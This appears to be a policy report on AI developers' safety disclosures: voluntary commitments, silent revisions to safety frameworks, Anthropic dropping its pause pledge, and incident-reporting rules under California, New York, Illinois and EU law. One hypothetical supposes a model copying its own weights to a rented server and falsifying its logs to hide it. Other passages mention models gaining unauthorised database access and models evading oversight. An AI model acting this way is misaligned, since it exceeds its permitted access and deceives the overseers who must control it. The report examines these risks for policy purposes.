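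Saeri and colleagues think AI reporting could follow the path of climate reporting, which began with voluntary statements in inconsistent formats. They cite research finding that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

### Promises too vague to test

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The White House set up no means of checking whether they did.

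In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, using the original wording, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had fulfilled each one. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. For each smaller commitment, a company got one point if the evidence was sufficient and none if it was not.

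The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score needs some allowance.

Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping many of the promises. One commitment, for example, was to "empowering trust and safety teams". A company might say it had done so by hiring ten people, while its critics might say the team had no power to delay a release. Since the commitment mentions neither hiring nor delays, neither side could prove the other wrong. The researchers wrote more specific criteria to give a score, but the companies had never agreed to those criteria.

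The promises were unclear about which models they covered. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. Under a literal reading, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader could have signed without taking on any obligations. The version that companies signed in September instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best model.

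This vagueness is the second limit. It protects companies from criticism, but it also hurts those that behave well, because they cannot prove they have kept a promise with no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also want commitments to fit each company, since some of the 16 do not develop large models and have few weights to protect.

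Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because many of these companies were already testing their models and paying people to report security flaws. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what the companies would have done without them.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weight security matters because a thief who copied the weights of a frontier model could run it without any of the developer's controls. A zero meant only that Wang and colleagues had not found sufficient public evidence. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it to avoid helping attackers, while a company with poor security might put an impressive description on its website.

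The economic argument fails for security even if the audience is suspicious. Customers can treat silence as a bad sign only if a company with good security would normally prove it in public. When companies with good and bad security both have a sensible reason to keep quiet, customers can learn little from their silence. Published descriptions are not much better because of a third limit, unverifiability. Readers cannot inspect the security measures described, although an outside examiner with access to the company could.

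Test results have a milder form of the same problem. Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many evaluations of their models but often give too little detail for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that scores 90% on a chemistry exam may know chemistry or may have seen the questions and answers during training. Developers are best placed to check for this overlap, and readers need their findings to interpret the score.

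A correct result can also become misleading within a month of publication, because developers alter models that are already in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on how well they disclose such changes. They averaged 44.4% of the available points, with OpenAI highest at 62.2% and Meta lowest. The study also covered seven companies that run other developers' models for customers. Six met three of the four criteria for openness, but they were weak at disclosing changes such as quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization can affect a model's answers, so a customer may be using a slightly different model from the one described in the system card.

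### Promises that change

A company can also keep a precise promise and then replace it. Safety frameworks change often, and developers usually publish some account of what is new, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change a reader could learn from those accounts.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks. He split each document into individual commitments, 710 in all, and compared each version with the next. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company (for example, by replacing "we will test" with "we may test"), how much the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Moving a sentence to another page was not material.

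He then asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account of the revision would know about each change. It was announced if the reader would learn what had changed and in which direction. If the account pointed to the right group of commitments but not to the direction or substance of the change, it was partly announced. If the account gave no useful hint, the change was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

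- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes to its framework. Its blog post describes four properly, covers three more only with the phrase "revised the security requirements", and omits the other three. The non-disclosure rate is 60% on a strict count, which includes the three vaguely described changes, and 30% on a lenient count, which includes only the omitted ones.

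The real figures are very similar. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions for which a company had published an account. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Form of the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
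| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Several companies also replaced a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which contained material changes.

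Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version kept only a clause on outside evaluation that left the matter to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI that substantially accelerates research, for example by doubling the rate of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the example and the dates, leaving a comparison with "historical rates" that gave outsiders no number to dispute, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

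Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the main framework. Companies were less open about these changes. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. He does not claim that companies did this deliberately, since changelog authors may be proudest of what they have added.

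The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, the share of changes that weakened or removed a commitment drops to about 48%. So frameworks did not become weaker overall by anything close to three to one, and some may have become stronger. But the 75% figure does suggest that a company is more likely to loosen an existing promise than to tighten it.

The study's main weakness is its coding. Anthropic's Claude made the first pass through the 710 commitments, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, settled the disputed cases. No second person coded the documents independently. Zhu checked the results by having Claude repeat the work and by giving a sample to two other models, both also versions of Claude. They agreed well on whether a change was material. On whether the company had announced it, they scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for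 even tentative conclusions. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. The lenient rate is also uncertain, because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced when he re-examined doubtful cases. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the rates to 49% and 20%. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusual. It seems safe to conclude that readers who rely on a company's summary will miss a good deal, but less safe to quote the exact percentages or rank the companies by them.

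Developers can disclose every change to their frameworks by publishing a redline, a copy of the new document with all alterations marked, which any company with a word processor can produce. In an Anthropic revision that Zhu examined in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two. Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies to publish redlines. It did so for five revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. California and the EU now require developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but neither requires a complete list of those changes.

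### Anthropic's pledge to pause

That February revision also removed the industry's best-known voluntary promise. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic also warned in that version that it might revise the policy.

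Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. When announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

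Anthropic was open about the main change to its safety policy. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company also told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

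In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If Anthropic, which had made safety its main selling point, could not keep such a promise, they saw little reason to expect other companies to.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later revise.

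This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but a damaging one for anyone who had relied on the pledge. A company is most tempted to skip a pause when it faces competition, and the warning let Anthropic withdraw its promise in just that situation. The critics were wrong if they thought the text ruled this out, but right that the pledge protected the public much less than it appeared to.

Anthropic's argument about competitors may still be correct. A pause by one careful company could leave the field to careless ones, and keeping a promise does no good if it makes a disaster more likely. But Anthropic alone decided that conditions had changed, that the pledge no longer served its purpose and what should replace it. Under the four-part test, the company gave an explanation, and anyone could question or condemn it in public, but nobody could insist on an answer, and the only consequence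 was bad publicity. Revocability, the fourth limit, therefore means that a company can change its mind just when a promise becomes hard to keep, without asking the people it made the promise to.

Publishing the pledge still did some good. It let outsiders compare the two versions and ask why parts had been removed, and Anthropic had to defend its decision in public. But the most prominent change drew attention away from smaller ones. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, 27 of which Anthropic's account did not identify even in general terms. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, less than six weeks later.

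Other developers have also made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. According to Zhu, the second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections, and OpenAI announced this in its changelog. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model would add beyond the risk from models competitors have already released.

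The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The institute is an advocacy body that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It says its index is meant to put pressure on companies' reputations. Seven experts, several of whom also campaign on AI risk, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. The grades are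 best read as the opinion of well-informed critics.

Those critics gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The leading companies did much better on disclosure than on preparing for the worst outcomes. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for what the index calls existential safety, while OpenAI got a B- and a D+. Even when a developer publishes an honest, detailed plan for controlling very advanced AI, experts may conclude that it would not work.

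The panel urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the pause pledge, but its objections had little visible effect on the company's overall grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Anthropic first in July 2025, while the pledge was still in force, with a C+ and a score of 2.64. A year later, more than four months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic ranked first again, with a C+ and a score of 2.66. The panel also considered many other factors, some of which may have improved. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue shows that customers did not abandon the company either.

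## Disclosure required by law

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nothing outside the company bound it to the pledge. When the law requires disclosure, legislators decide which documents a developer must publish and by when, and officials can take the developer to court if a document is missing or misleading. California has had such a law since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules for the most powerful models since August 2026.

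### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill, to which the technology industry had objected, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

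*California SB 53 September 2025* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, a start-up with $100 million of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases the model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The start-up must also report serious incidents to the state, but it does not have to publish a safety framework or any test results. The act's penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would owe no penalty under the act if it ignored these duties.

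A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can put these summaries in a system card.

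These disclosures concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition excludes job losses and discrimination against job applicants, however many people they affect.

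The bill does not specify how good a developer's framework has to be. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous and still comply, as long as it described the threshold.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. The law also prohibits misleading the public about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The main advance on voluntary disclosure is that the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its published commitments. A developer can still avoid a violation by loosening its framework first. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

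Companies can also keep their firmest promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause pledge, as a voluntary policy. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, designed to fit the state laws. Anyone who wants to know whether a promise is legally binding now has to check which document it is in.

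### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and it was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Legislators had already removed a requirement for outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

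Much of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies California's SB 53 word for word. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them, a small difference that may matter in court. New York also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

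New York is also setting up a permanent office to administer the law. Large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened in autumn 2026 (The Paypers, 2026). They must renew the registration every two years and name staff who will answer officials' questions. Privately held developers must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. The office will publish the names of registered companies, which should make clear which developers the law covers. Outsiders can't easily tell this in California, because developers there don't have to publish how much computing power they used, which determines whether they passed the threshold.

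The office can write rules, and the act allows it to consider further reporting requirements. It could use that power to fill some of the gaps in the act, although a developer might argue that a particular demand went beyond the act's purpose. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services is responsible for receiving reports, but SB 53 itself does not entitle it to demand more documents when a report is vague.

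Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is largely the same law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it makes one important addition, an annual audit by an outside firm. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and some other duties begin a year later. In the engrossed bill, which predates the signed act, the duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028. The developer has 30 days after receiving each audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

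New York and Illinois copied California's rules on redacting published documents. In Illinois, the attorney general can request the audit report, but that copy is also redacted, at least under the engrossed bill.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models have passed 10²⁶, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. According to CSIS, the European rules also cover harms that the American state laws do not, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage.

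A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Most of the leading American developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

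Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, generally before releasing the model. The public gets much less. Besides the training data summary that the act requires, the code expects signatories to publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, officials and the public read the same published framework, and officials receive only a few extra filings. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it, so Europeans depend more than Californians do on officials reading the reports carefully.

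| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million revenue for the full duties | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
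| Published documents | Framework, reasons for changing it, report on each model | Same, plus the office's list of registered developers | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data, and some summaries of safety documents |
| Confidential filings | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Framework, model reports, incident reports, technical documentation on request |
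| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the act, 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a state office for registration | Attorney general | European Commission |

All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

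### One incident under four laws

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU's code sells a model in Europe and America and also uses a version of it to run experiments in its laboratory. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has copied its own weights to a rented server and falsified its logs to hide it. No one is hurt, and the developer shuts the server down by lunchtime. The same morning, its safety staff conclude that the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

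The incident counts under the state laws because the model deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Under the code, a model copying its own weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

| Date | What the developer or officials must do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2027, 9 a.m. | The developer reports to New York's office and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Nothing |
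| 6 March 2027 | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office | Nothing |
| 16 March 2027 | The developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| January 2028 | California and New York publish annual reports | Anonymous totals that include the incident |
| January 2029 | Illinois publishes its first annual report | Anonymous totals that include the incident |

New York's deadline would matter more than California's, because a company that has written a report for one state has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to the other. But the state reports are exempt from public-records requests, so faster reporting would not help the public. Ten months later, the public could learn, for example, that developers had reported four incidents in California, but not which companies were involved.

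The public might find out sooner in other ways, though none guarantees an account of what happened. If the developer changed its framework in response, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A listed company might have to tell its investors. Officials could brief legislators, and someone could leak the story.

New York and California also start their deadlines at different points. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". Under California's rule, a company whose safety staff spent three weeks debating whether a model's behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe could argue that it discovered nothing reportable until the debate ended.

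Small changes to the facts would have removed the duty to report under the three state laws. If human hackers had stolen the weights and nobody had been hurt, the developer would not have had to report the theft, because those laws count theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer would still have had to tell the EU within five days. If the model had broken into another company's database without deceiving its own developer, the state laws would have required a report only if people had been injured or the damage had reached catastrophic levels. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Legislators wrote the definitions to spare officials large numbers of minor reports, but the definitions also exclude near misses, from which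 officials could learn about a danger before it kills anyone.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each model they "deploy", which the law defines as making the model available to someone outside the company. A developer could use a new model for months to write code and design experiments for its successor without publishing anything about the new model.

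SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models partly through confidential reports. The developer's public framework must explain how it manages this risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the risk. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. New York and Illinois have the same requirement, but officials there must agree to any other schedule.

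These summaries are the first regular reports on unreleased models that American law has required of developers. They could be thin, because none of the three laws specifies what a summary must contain. A developer might describe every experiment in which its model tried to avoid supervision, or it might send one paragraph saying that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable. Under SB 53, California officials could not compel a developer that sent only the paragraph to write more unless they could show that the summary did not comply with the law.

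In Europe, the act generally applies once a company has placed a model on the market. Its recitals exclude models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. Research on a company's next model may well fall under this exclusion. Signatories to the code are asked to consider risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but this is most useful for models a company plans to sell.

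None of these laws specifically requires a developer to report how much of its research AI now does. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that this would give Washington a closer look at the practice while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

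A requirement like this would need to define carefully what companies must measure. Anthropic has volunteered that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts. Suppose Claude writes 80% of a team's code, but people choose all the experiments. Claude's share of the research is 80% if measured by code written and zero if measured by experiments chosen. A company free to choose its own measure could report whichever figure suited it and change the measure the following year. Regulators would learn more by asking for several figures, such as the share of experiments that AI proposed and the share that people reviewed beforehand.

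### Research priorities and budgets

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require a developer to explain how it manages the risks of the models it has decided to build. None of these three American laws requires it to explain why it decided to build them, or to disclose its research priorities, its research budget or the share it spends on safety.

The only financial information on New York's registration form will be about who owns the company. The EU requires somewhat more. Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office that covers a model's main design choices, the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise, the computing power used in training and the model's energy consumption. Signatories to the code must also give systemic risk management enough staff, money and computing power. An official could therefore ask why a developer trained a model in a certain way,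 or whether its safety team had enough computing power. But the documentation is confidential, and because it describes one model at a time, even the official would not see which projects the company had rejected or what it planned next.

Two developers could therefore publish almost identical frameworks while one uses 20% of its research computing for safety and the other uses 1%. The public could not detect this difference even by reading every document the laws require.

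Several arguments support leaving spending out of these laws. Legislators designed the laws to prevent disasters, and a company can spend a lot on safety and still release a dangerous model. Companies that had to report spending would also classify as much work as possible as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could defend counting the whole cost as safety research or as product development. Rivals could learn from detailed research plans, and a company might argue that forcing it to publish them violated its right to free speech. These objections are stronger against publishing plans for future models than against reporting one total for safety computing each year, along with the definition used.

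### California's first year

In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By November there was still no official count of incidents, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual totals until January 2027.

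In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report has a similar view of the law, which it describes as "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The evidence is also supposed to help legislators write better laws later.

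So far California relies more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave some basic matters for California to decide as it implements the law, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They nonetheless call SB 53 a critical first step. Several contributors have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These jobs give them useful knowledge of the subject, but also mean that some of them work for organisations the report concerns.

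The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as highly capable at hacking. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

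Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about whether a company had kept its word. Now the attorney general could ask a court to decide it. But the court would have to start with OpenAI's own text, and the more ambiguous the text, the harder it is to prove a violation. The state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to state exactly which safeguards apply at which threshold. Without such a rule, a careful lawyer would advise a developer to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

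### Congress and the states

The Trump administration prefers a single, lighter national law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 remained in force. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override existing and future state laws, according to CSIS.

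Congress can override state disclosure laws because federal law takes precedence over state law, a principle called pre-emption. A federal act may explicitly forbid states from regulating a subject. If it doesn't, state laws usually survive unless they conflict with it. The wording of a federal disclosure law would therefore mainly determine whether it adds to state laws or replaces them.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, but none had become law by late November 2026. In *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam reports that the bipartisan proposals would variously require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The administration has so far relied on voluntary measures, such as an arrangement that lets companies give the government access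 to their models before release.

In September 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, announced a bill devoted to disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission, which already polices deceptive business practices, would enforce it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A federal regulator could investigate developers across the country, whereas each state has to find its own staff and technical experts.

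Anthropic has proposed the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which would require only the largest developers to publish their safety practices. Anthropic offered it for use at state, federal or international level, so a legislature could adopt it without overriding another's law. CSIS counted it among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and was surprised that the proposal included no measures to protect model weights, since these are among a developer's most valuable assets.

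California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Even without pre-emption, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, as long as the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, although developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. A developer could therefore avoid filing separate reports on the same incident even if Congress did not override any state law.

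Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) disagrees, partly because the law gives officials no emergency powers. If a report revealed an imminent catastrophe, the office that received it could pass on the warning but could not use SB 53 to order the developer to stop. A federal law copied from California's would have the same gap, and if it also overrode state laws, it would end New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits.

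## Examination by outsiders

Developers themselves write the safety frameworks, test results and incident reports that the state laws require. From 2028, Illinois's outside auditors will check that developers comply. This is an examination, which here means checking a claim using access that the public lacks, for example to an unreleased model, internal records or staff.

Outsiders could check a developer's claim that it has its AI agents under control, agents being models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code. An outsider could test the model by giving it chances to misbehave. An auditor could check whether the company's staff monitor the agents as its policy says and whether anyone acts on the alerts. If an agent escaped the developer's control, a reviewer could investigate what it did and why nobody stopped it. Testing the model is no substitute for auditing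 the company, because a model might behave well in a test while the company's monitoring is broken.

Until recently, companies invited outsiders mostly to test models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. This definition leaves out much of what an auditor would ask.

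How far readers can trust an outside examiner depends largely on who selects it, who pays it, what access it gets and who may publish the findings. A company that selects its own examiner can avoid the toughest one. If the company also pays, the examiner may be lenient to keep the contract. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. An examiner with too little access may honestly reach a wrong conclusion, and a company that controls publication can suppress accurate findings.

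Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, also want overseers to have fixed terms and funding that the company cannot withdraw, and want the company to reply to them in public. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts. By the board's count, Meta has also adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are recommending a version of their own institution, and judging a post is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. But Meta agreed to obey outsiders on some questions, which AI developers have rarely done.

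### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were buying weapons that did not work as promised. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions close to combat. The services run the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major weapons and judges whether the weapons work. The manufacturer's employees generally cannot take part unless they would also help to operate the weapon in war.

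The office meets the four conditions well. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds the office. The director has a legal right to the department's records and sends an annual report to Congress and the defence secretary, who can add comments. Anyone can read most of the report, though since 2022 the office has put some findings in a restricted edition.

A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on it. The director cannot cancel it, but the defence secretary and Congress can. In 1985 the secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, on which the army had spent about $1.8 billion, because tests showed it was little better than existing weapons.

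The office also covers weapons that use AI, and in December 2024 it issued a manual for testing them. Suppose an army buys software that learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in deserts. The manufacturer could truthfully report high accuracy, but the software might be useless in a snowy forest. Operational testers should discover this before the army relies on the software.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office's staff from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The director kept the same legal duties. The law requires the office to have enough staff but does not set a number, so Hegseth could halve the staff without asking Congress to change the office's powers.

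### Four levels of audit

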